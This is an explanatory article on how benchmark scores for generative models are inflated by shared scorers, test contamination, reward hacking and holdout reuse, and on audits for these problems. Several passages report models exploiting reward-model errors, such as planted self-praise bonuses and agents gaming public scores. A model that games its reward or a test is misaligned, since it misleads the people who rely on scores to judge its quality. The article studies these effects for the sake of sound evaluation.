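# Reward-model leakage and benchmark contamination in the evaluation of generative models

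## How generative models are trained and scored, and where test information can enter

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a written request, the prompt. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which consist of a fixed list of prompts and a scorer (or judge) that grades each model's outputs. Both parts are often public, so developers can use either one while training a model, deliberately or by accident. The benchmark score may then rise by more than the model has improved.

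In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do better on prompts such as "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign". GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts of this sort, grades images with an object detector and a colour classifier. Liu and colleagues used this grading pipeline as the training signal and then reported the model's accuracy on GenEval, which rose from 63% to 95%. They removed the test prompts from the training set, along with variants that only swapped the two objects, but the scorer was the same in training and in the test. The 32-point gain may come from better composition, from producing images that this particular detector accepts, or from both, and a GenEval score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

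### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with text about state governors, gambling law and calendar facts.

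Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Lambert divides it into instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which steers it towards answers that people like; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the result. Image generators go through a similar sequence, with captioned pictures in place of plain text.

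Imitation needs an example of a good output. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, and so whatever supplies the score shapes the model. A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For one prompt, the current model generates a group of G outputs. A reward model, meaning any model or program whose score serves as the training signal, rates each of them. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

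$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An update to the model's weights raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. In a language model, every token of an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

The counting reward in Flow-GRPO is one minus the counting error, taken as a share of the number requested. For the prompt "a photo of four giraffes", if the detector finds 4, 3, 2 and 5 giraffes in a group of four images, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0. Training pushes the model towards the four-giraffe image and away from the two-giraffe image. If the detector had mistaken two reflections in a pond for two more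 giraffes, the two-giraffe image would have earned the same push as the correct one, because the calculation uses the detector's counts whether or not they are right.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail. With pass-or-fail scores, if one output in sixteen passes, its advantage is about 3.9; if half pass, each passing output has an advantage of 1. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare trick that fools the scorer when it first appears.

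GRPO is usually combined with two restraints. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of an output. The other penalises drift from the starting model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both restrain movement towards whatever the reward favours, but neither adds information about quality.

Flow-matching image generators turn random noise into a picture along a fixed path, so the individual steps have no usable probabilities for the algorithm to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues adapted the method by adding noise at each step, which creates probabilities the algorithm can adjust while leaving the overall distribution of images unchanged.

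### What does the scoring

Rules are the simplest scorers. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result, or run code against tests. For pictures that must contain lettering, Liu and colleagues counted the character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text, divided by the length of the request, and subtracted the result from one. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75. A rule can also reward something unrelated to quality. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) rewarded an image model for small compressed files in one run and large ones in another, and the file sizes moved in the requested direction both times.

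GenEval is a pipeline that applies rules to the output of perception models. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) generated its prompts by filling six templates with object names from the 80 classes of the MS COCO image collection, eleven basic colours, the numbers two to four and four relative positions.

| Task | Prompts | Template | What the image must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a [object] | object present |
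| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a [object A] and a [object B] | both present |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of [number] [object]s | exact count |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a [colour] [object] | object present, colour correct |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a [object A] [position] a [object B] | both present, centres far enough apart in the right direction |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a [colour A] [object A] and a [colour B] [object B] | both present, each in its own colour |

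To check an image for the brown giraffe and the white stop sign, GenEval first runs Mask2Former, a detector trained on MS COCO that outlines every object it finds. The pipeline keeps objects detected with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 for counting prompts, because the detector otherwise reports too many. If either the giraffe or the stop sign is missing, the image fails. Otherwise, the pipeline crops the image to each object and paints the background grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, then compares the giraffe crop with "a photo of a brown giraffe", "a photo of a white giraffe" and so on through the candidate colours, and does the same for the stop sign. The image passes only if the best match is the correct colour for both objects. GenEval averages these pass/fail results within each task and then across the six tasks. Realism, lighting and anatomy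 affect the score only if a defect stops the detector from recognising an object.

The reward in Flow-GRPO differs from the benchmark's pass-or-fail score only in granting partial credit, for instance when the object count is right but the colour is wrong. Both use the same detector, so they share its errors.

Ghosh and colleagues checked the pipeline against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. It agreed with annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On images where all annotators agreed, the pipeline matched them 91% of the time. Its known mistakes include errors on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art. The agreement figures come from images that nobody had optimised against the detector, and agreement has drifted since 2023, as the section on human relabelling describes.

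Preference models replace rules with a statistical summary of human choices. Annotators pick the better of two images for the same prompt, and developers fit a scoring function r so that the probability of preferring image a to image b equals σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a PickScore of 21.7 means little without another image's score to compare it with. PickScore builds on CLIP and about 500,000 choices from the Pick-a-Pic collection, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Ban and colleagues consider that it mainly captures aesthetic appeal and is largely insensitive to fine details of the prompt. HPSv2 also adapts CLIP, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text model (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*).

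A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge, as can a vision-language model when the output is an image. In *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini receives an image, its prompt and one criterion at a time, and returns 1 or 0. Ban and colleagues break each prompt into a chain of dependent yes-or-no questions. If the picture has no giraffe, the question of whether the giraffe is brown counts as failed without being asked. The score is the share of questions answered yes. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, matched a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. Text benchmarks for creative writing and open-ended chat also use general-purpose models as judges.

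### Three routes for test information

Test information can enter through the training prompts. Prompt contamination is the presence of evaluation prompts, or close copies, in the training data. Template overlap means that training prompts share the benchmark's sentence patterns and vocabulary without repeating its exact prompts. Liu and colleagues avoided prompt contamination but had complete template overlap, because they generated their training prompts with GenEval's own scripts. UniRL-Zero did the same with 50,000 generated prompts. Template overlap can raise a score even without reinforcement learning. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that about 7,000 image-text pairs in the public dataset BLIP3o-60k nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. A model fine-tuned on the full dataset scored 84.95 on GenEval, compared with 80.88 when fine-tuned without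 those pairs. The score on DPG-Bench, which uses long descriptive prompts, barely changed.

Reward-model leakage occurs when a model is trained using the scorer that later evaluates it, or using a related reward that shares the scorer's errors. *PromptRL* (2026) trained separate image models on GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore, and reported scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 24.05 on those same measures. According to Ban and colleagues, papers on reinforcement learning for images usually report progress on the reward family they trained on, or on benchmarks meant to measure the same quality.

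The remaining, less visible route is the reward model's own training data, which may overlap the benchmark even when the generative model's prompts do not. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a reward model for agents that operate computers and lists three points where test information can enter: the examples used to train the reward model, the search for its instructions, and the regression that produces its final score. Its developers kept every benchmark task goal out of the training examples. They tuned the instructions on separate reference sets, one of them about 20 human-annotated recordings, without using the benchmark's correct verdicts.

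Leakage can also occur when a reward model scores the same samples it was trained on. *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training* (2026) trains a language model to generate synthetic tables, using rewards from a classifier that distinguishes real rows from synthetic ones. In a control that deliberately introduced this leak, the classifier scored generated rows it had also been trained on. The output often looked deceptively close to the real data by statistical distance, but did substantially worse on a test of whether an attacker can tell which real records the model had trained on.

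*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) sorts leakage in ordinary prediction tasks in a similar way, by whether it occurs through shared records, near-duplicate features, or repeated queries to the evaluator. One of its tasks isolates the effect of repeated queries. The labels are fair coin flips, so accuracy without leakage is 50%, and anything reliably above that must come from fitting the particular public labels. Reinforcement learning against a benchmark's scorer also queries the evaluator repeatedly, at every training step.

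### What a gain can show

The value of a reported gain depends mostly on whether training included the evaluation prompts and whether the scorer that grades the result also supplied the reward.

| | Same scorer as in training | Different scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts seen in training** | The model can satisfy this scorer on these prompts | The outputs improved on these prompts by a second standard; other prompts remain untested |
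| **Prompts unseen** | The ability to satisfy this scorer carries over to new prompts; whether people would agree remains untested | The improvement carries over to new prompts and a second standard, as far as both are really separate |

Training on GenEval's 553 prompts with GenEval's detector would fall in the top left cell, where a gain could have almost any explanation. The Flow-GRPO result belongs in the bottom left cell. It does show some generalisation, but of success with this detector. A version trained on 60 object classes still improved its score from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 classes not used in that training.

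The case in the top right cell is less common. In *PSYEVO*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a counselling chatbot that updates itself while it works through the benchmark's 100 simulated clients. Qwen3-32B judged its candidate replies during learning, and a different model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored the finished transcripts. The two models' judgments were still related, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.63. The chatbot scored 7.68 overall, compared with 7.03 for its underlying model, though Yan and colleagues caution that the gain may not hold with a different client simulator. They define reward leakage as evaluation information flowing into learning, and their audit checks whether external scores enter the prompts or updates.

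Ban and colleagues' experiment belongs in the bottom-right cell. They drew 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 separate test prompts from the same pool of real user requests, trained with a reward that combined their checklist with PickScore, and had Gemini-3-Flash compare the results. The separation is incomplete because Gemini-3-Pro had written the checklist questions. The 1,899 human votes they collected are the better evidence, and these agreed with the judge on the direction of every comparison. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) belongs in the same cell. It trained on MS COCO captions after removing 186 that nearly matched GenEval prompts and 5 that nearly matched DPG-Bench prompts, and it kept the benchmarks' scorers out of the reward. However, GenEval's object names also come from MS COCO.

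Both axes are matters of degree. A newly worded prompt may follow an old template, and a held-out scorer (one not used in training) may share data, architecture or errors with the reward. Hong and colleagues tested for such errors directly on 202 image pairs, each with one sound image and one visibly malformed one. Eight reward models, including HPS, ImageReward and an object detector, picked the sound image between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing one of these models with another would therefore do little to expose a generator that produces malformed objects.

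The grid is most useful when a study changes one factor at a time. A study can grade the same outputs with both the training reward (the proxy score) and a stronger or independent judge (the reference score), so that any gap is due to the scorers. It can also keep the scorer and replace the prompts to see how much the scores depend on the prompts.

### Reward hacking, memorised answers and prompts without an answer key

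Leakage is a property of the evaluation setup, whereas reward hacking happens during training, when the model raises its reward by exploiting the reward's errors and its outputs don't improve. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, requiring performance on the true objective to get worse. Either can occur without the other. A model trained on GenEval's detector may really have learned to place objects correctly. A model trained on HPS may drift towards garish, over-saturated colours, as Hong and colleagues observed. A benchmark with an unrelated scorer could reveal this drift, but one that also used HPS would score it as an improvement.

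In ordinary pretraining contamination, by contrast, the model memorises answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited other test items that its input did not contain, covering 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval. It also recited the reference solutions, including a typo in one of them. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH rise with model size and with the number of copies of the test set in the pretraining data, sharply at around 100 copies.

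Many prompts for open-ended generation have no such answer to recite. GenEval contains no reference picture of a brown giraffe beside a white stop sign, and a creative-writing prompt has no correct story. But information about what the scorer rewards can still leak. For GenEval, that means distinct, plainly coloured, easily detected objects. A model can learn these preferences from a reward or from training pairs like those in BLIP3o-60k, where each templated prompt comes with an image from a stronger generator.

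Filters that search for copied text catch only some of the ways test information can enter training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five instruction-following and writing benchmarks and removed 27 likely copies. It kept prompts that shared only a task type or template, because a stricter rule would have flagged generic phrasing. Such filters cannot detect a reward that favours the same qualities as the benchmark's judge, because there is no copied text to find.

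## Theory: why optimising a score inflates it

An output can score highly because it is good, because the scorer favours outputs of that kind, or by chance. In symbols,

$$S = T + B + \varepsilon$$

where S is the score, T is true quality, B is the scorer's bias on this output, which recurs every time it grades the output, and ε is noise that changes from one grading to the next. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, use this decomposition for systems that improve themselves, and Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it for language-model judges. GenEval's detector gives the same image the same grade each time, so its errors are nearly all B. A language model that samples its verdicts also has some ε.

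Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring outputs keeps a high S, whatever made it high. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, an output that scores s points above average has an expected quality of

$$E[T \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

above average, and the same formula gives the expected bias and noise, with their own variances on top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the version with a single error term. Selection therefore raises all three parts, each in proportion to how much it varies.

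Training has a similar effect. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights the starting model's output probabilities in proportion to exp(ηS), where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. With normal distributions, this raises average quality T by η·Var(T) and average bias B by η·Var(B). Noise raises the recorded reward of whichever outputs an update reinforces, but it averages out over many updates. It inflates the score again when the developer compares checkpoints on the benchmark and publishes the best one.

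### The best of sixteen

Suppose that quality T and total error E are independent standard normal variables, and that a picker keeps whichever of 16 outputs has the highest score, S = T + E. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. S has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Because T and E have equal variances, each contributes about 1.25 to that score. Selection therefore improves quality on average, but half of the expected gain in score is error.

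The scores in this example correlate with quality at 0.71, so the scorer isn't bad. In general, the share of the gain that is real equals the square of that correlation. The correlation that matters is the one among outputs for the same prompt, because those are the outputs that compete. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole set but at only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts being easier than others. Picking by this judge captured 21% of the gain available from perfect picking. The normal model predicts 27%, and ties, which occurred in 67% of pairwise comparisons, plausibly account for some of the shortfall. GRPO also compares outputs within a prompt, so a judge's overall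 agreement with people is a poor guide to its value as a reward.

### What a held-out judge reports

Now let a held-out judge grade the winner. It sees the same quality T but makes its own error E′, also with variance one, which correlates with the picker's error at ρ. Selection raised E by 1.25 on average, so it raised E′ by 1.25ρ. The held-out judge therefore reports 1.25 + 1.25ρ, which is the picker's score multiplied by

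$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

At ρ = 0.6, the gain measured by the held-out judge is about 2.00, while the true gain is 1.25. The two are equal only at ρ = 0. In this example, the held-out judge overstates the gain by a proportion equal to ρ, so a correlation of 0.6 means an overstatement of 60%. A gain measured by a judge that took no part in training can therefore still be partly error.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges err on the same items by correlating their mistakes on pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Because these correlations are between right-or-wrong verdicts rather than continuous errors, putting them into the formula gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

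| Judges compared | Error correlation ρ | Held-out judge's report (true gain 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.25 |
| Frontier with open-weight | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| Three frontier judges from different providers | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 2.50 |

The three frontier judges were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not ensure that its errors are independent. A more accurate judge can still be better for checking scores, because the overstatement depends on the size of its errors as well as their correlation. If the held-out judge's errors in the example are half as large, it reports 1.62 at ρ = 0.6.

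Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When a panel audits a trained model, its judges' errors may also correlate with the training reward's error. If that correlation is ρ for every judge, the panel's average overstates the gain by the same proportion however many judges it has, because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each judge but not the part they share with the reward.

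A judge may also share errors with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. If this bias is constant, it need not distort the measured gain from training, since it raises the scores before and after by the same amount. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters scored outputs from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but that optimisation did not widen the gap.

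### Fresh prompts do not remove shared errors

Chen and colleagues turn this into a general result about audits. They write the audit grader's error as λB + ξ, where B is the bias of the judge used in development, λ is the extent to which the auditor shares it, and ξ averages zero for any system that development might select. Then

$$\text{expected audited gain} - \text{expected true gain} = \lambda \cdot E[B_{\text{final}} - B_{\text{initial}}]$$

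In the best-of-16 example, λ equals ρ and the bias rose by 1.25, so at ρ = 0.6 the overstatement is again 0.75. If λ is positive and every accepted change raises the bias by at least δ, the audit overstates the gain by an average of at least λδ per accepted change. Many small, individually plausible improvements can therefore add up to a large error that also appears in the audit.

Neither the number of evaluation prompts nor their novelty appears in the equation. New prompts make it more plausible that ξ averages zero, but they do not change λ. Flow-GRPO kept GenEval's detector, so λ was close to one in its audit.

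Chen and colleagues point out that λ can only be estimated against a reference whose errors are unrelated to B, such as an executable check, a fixed labelled set or an expert panel with measured agreement. They cite a self-play experiment in which a judge came to accept false positives that judges from other model families also accepted, so a different model name is poor evidence that a judge's errors are unrelated. Most of what people care about in open-ended writing and images has no executable check, so estimating λ there usually requires human labels.

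### Where the assumptions fail

The factor (1 + ρ)/2 assumes normal distributions, errors independent of quality, error variances equal to the variance of quality, and a common scale for both judges. It also assumes that the outputs produced after optimisation resemble those on which the errors were measured. Changing the variances changes only the proportions, but violations of the other assumptions can make quality fall instead of rise.

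Rare but very large errors in the score can make selecting from more outputs reduce quality. Suppose that in the example one output in 10,000 also receives a bonus of 20 points regardless of its quality. A sample of 16 almost never includes such an output, so the expected quality of the top-scoring output is still 1.25. With a sample of 1,000, it is about 2.1. A sample of 30,000 usually includes a few outputs with the bonus, and one of them then scores highest, so expected quality falls to about 0.65 while the expected score is about 20. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Under a KL penalty, some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy under the penalty does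 improve true quality, and a weak enough penalty allows any amount of improvement.

The effect of optimisation also depends on how the reward's errors relate to output quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty rewards in a model small enough to solve exactly, where the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. The first overrates poor outputs that the policy rarely produces. As optimisation strengthens, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. A short trial run would reveal only the second fault, because true reward initially rises under the first.

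The feature a biased scorer favours can also correlate with quality at first. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started earlier when the favoured feature tended to accompany successful answers at the beginning of training, because learning the task then also taught the model the feature. The model never learned to exploit the bias in the other two settings, so a flawed scorer does not guarantee inflation within a given training budget.

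### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

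They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial model. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the number of samples as log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 1.84 for the best of 16. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

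R is zero for the initial model. The constant α describes how efficiently optimisation improves quality at first, and β describes how fast that efficiency decays. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The reinforcement-learning formula for R cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

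The normal model explains the shape of the curve at small distances. Under the exponential reweighting described earlier, score and quality both rise linearly with d, and quality rises half as fast in the example with equal variances. Because quality never turns down in this model, Gao and colleagues attribute its slower rise to ordinary selection on error, but most of β to the optimised outputs moving away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping.

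One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

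Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for a comparable change in reward, so equal values of d do not mean equal optimisation across methods. However, the gold reward was a model of the same type as the proxies, so it may have shared their errors and missed some of the damage.

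*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

### When quality levels off and when it falls

More recent work shows that a fall is common but not inevitable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards and prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

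$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The proof rests on two limits. A policy that stays within K of its starting point can only favour good answers so much, and M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. The ceiling grows very slowly with data: squaring the number of comparisons multiplies it by about 1.4.

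Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across proxy sizes and optimisation methods, even when about a third of the labels were flipped. Their optimisation reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model, so the result has not yet been tested on a policy that learns to produce new kinds of output.

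Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty and saw the gold reward level off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600, then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. They credit the penalty, and an exploratory run with a looser penalty lost some quality. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty only stopped the run earlier along the same curve of gold reward against divergence, without improving the gold reward at a given divergence. The two findings are compatible if the penalty holds the policy near the top of that curve.

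In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics and tested on a different medical benchmark reached its best gold score, 31.2%, at about step 240. The gold score then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model whose reward was almost uncorrelated with correctness declined far earlier. Its accuracy on 84 held-out examples dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The KL divergence was below 0.01 during this drop, so keeping divergence small does not protect accuracy when the reward fails to track correctness.

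The type of penalty also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty when the proxy reward was heavy-tailed. Under Rényi divergences, a related family of distance measures that penalise large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does, the gold reward mostly rose and then levelled off.

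The proxy score rises whether the reference score levels off or falls, so the difference has limited bearing on how to read a benchmark score. The proxy overstates the gain even before the reference score peaks, as in the best-of-16 example. Later sections report measured gaps between proxy and reference scores in language models, and the same overfitting to a picker in image search.

### Learning a test set by asking it questions

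Scores also inflate when a developer repeatedly consults the same test items, even if the scorer is perfectly accurate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An imaginary analyst keeps a feature only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 features pass by luck. Each is right slightly more often than not on these points, so a vote among 500 of them is over 63% accurate on both the training and holdout sets, but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

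The analyst got information about the holdout labels through the yes-or-no checks, without training on them in the usual sense. Prasad and colleagues' coin-flip task, described in the previous section, gives AI agents the same opportunity. Among the accuracy gains that judges classed as reward hacking, the median gap between the public and hidden scores was 25 percentage points.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several finished models also inflates the score. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tests 99 proposals, none better than the original, and accepts each one that beats the current best score. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the loop accepts 4.2 proposals on average and reports a gain of 2.51 standard deviations of that error. On a benchmark of 553 pass-or-fail prompts, with one image each and a pass rate near 50%, that would be about five percentage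 points. The gain is smaller for real checkpoints because they tend to fail on the same prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect after 19 rounds of self-improvement. Loops that selected on 16 items had an average true gain of 6.2 points but overstated it by 10.8. With 256 items, the overstatement was 1.8 points.

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, a program that sits between the analyst and the holdout. If a result on the holdout is close to the result on the training set, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and counts the query against a fixed limit. The analyst learns that a model has overfitted without learning the holdout's peculiarities. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-flip experiment. Public benchmarks lack this protection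 because anyone can run the prompts and the scorer any number of times. The practical harm may still be moderate. Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, a data-science competition site, that found less overfitting than worst-case theory allows.

Unlike a shared scorer's bias, this problem disappears with new prompts from the same source, because the chance matches were specific to the old prompts.

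### Circularity and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks have a further problem, which he calls circularity. In Goodhart's law, the target T stays fixed while the measure S drifts away from it. Under circularity, the benchmark gradually changes what researchers mean by the capability, until S replaces T and systems that pass the test count as having the capability by definition.

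The two ideas differ in a way that would matter for GenEval. If "following a prompt" came to mean satisfying GenEval's detector, the whole 32-point gain in Flow-GRPO would be real by definition, and nobody would have a reason to look for leakage. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem that is narrower and easier to measure. When a system rewrites its own judge between rounds, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and a rising curve may reflect only the change of criterion.

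Circularity, however, adds little to the explanation of inflated scores. Kalaitzidis supports it with a conceptual argument and a close reading of one research proposal, but does not measure whether benchmarks change concepts of capability. A field that has absorbed a benchmark's assumptions will tend to build held-out scorers that share them, and for any particular gain the formula already represents this as a high ρ. People can still detect the error by judging the pictures against the request, provided they do not take their standard from the benchmark.

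## Audits of training data for benchmark prompts

A benchmark is contaminated when its prompts also appear, exactly or nearly, in the training data. Anyone with access to that data can check for this by comparing each benchmark prompt with the training prompts and counting the pairs that are too similar. Audits differ mainly in their criteria for similarity. Using new prompts avoids this overlap but does not remove the errors that a scorer shares with the reward.

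### Four ways to match a prompt

Normalised exact match is the strictest test. The auditor puts both prompts in lower case, strips punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two strings are identical.

N-gram tests look for shared runs of n consecutive words. An auditor can flag any shared run of a given length or measure the overlap as a proportion. Containment is the share of the benchmark prompt's n-grams that also occur in the training prompt. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of distinct n-grams in the two prompts together. The measures differ most when a short prompt sits inside a long one. If a 200-word training prompt includes an 11-word benchmark prompt word for word, containment at n = 5 is 100%, but the Jaccard index is only about 0.04. *Generation Navigator* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds from the reports on older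 language models, which are any shared run of 13 words, from GPT-3, and 70% containment of 8-word runs, from PaLM.

Embedding similarity can detect reworded prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Liu, Feng and colleagues treat 0.8 as the threshold for a near-duplicate.

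In template matching, the auditor writes out the benchmark's sentence patterns with blanks for the objects, colours and numbers, and counts the training prompts that fit them.

Take the GenEval-style prompt "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign". It has eleven words, and so seven runs of five words and four runs of eight. Suppose that the training data contain one of these variants instead:

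- Reordered: "a photo of a white stop sign and a brown giraffe"
- Recoloured: "a photo of a black giraffe and a white stop sign"
- Reworded: "brown giraffe standing next to a white stop sign"

| Test | Reordered | Recoloured | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised exact match | missed | missed | missed |
| 5-gram containment | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 8-gram containment | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
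| Embedding similarity | probably caught | probably caught | probably caught |
| Template matching | caught | caught | missed |

Changing one colour breaks all four 8-word runs, because they all include the fifth word of the eleven-word prompt. The embedding row gives expected results because the exact cosine depends on the model, but all three variants should score high because they share most of their words with the original. A high cosine also does not distinguish the reordered prompt, which describes the same picture, from the recoloured one, which describes a different picture.

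Template matching would also flag "a photo of a pink toaster and a green cow", which shares only its form with the original. An auditor has to decide whether to count this kind of match, called template overlap.

### Overlaps in public training sets

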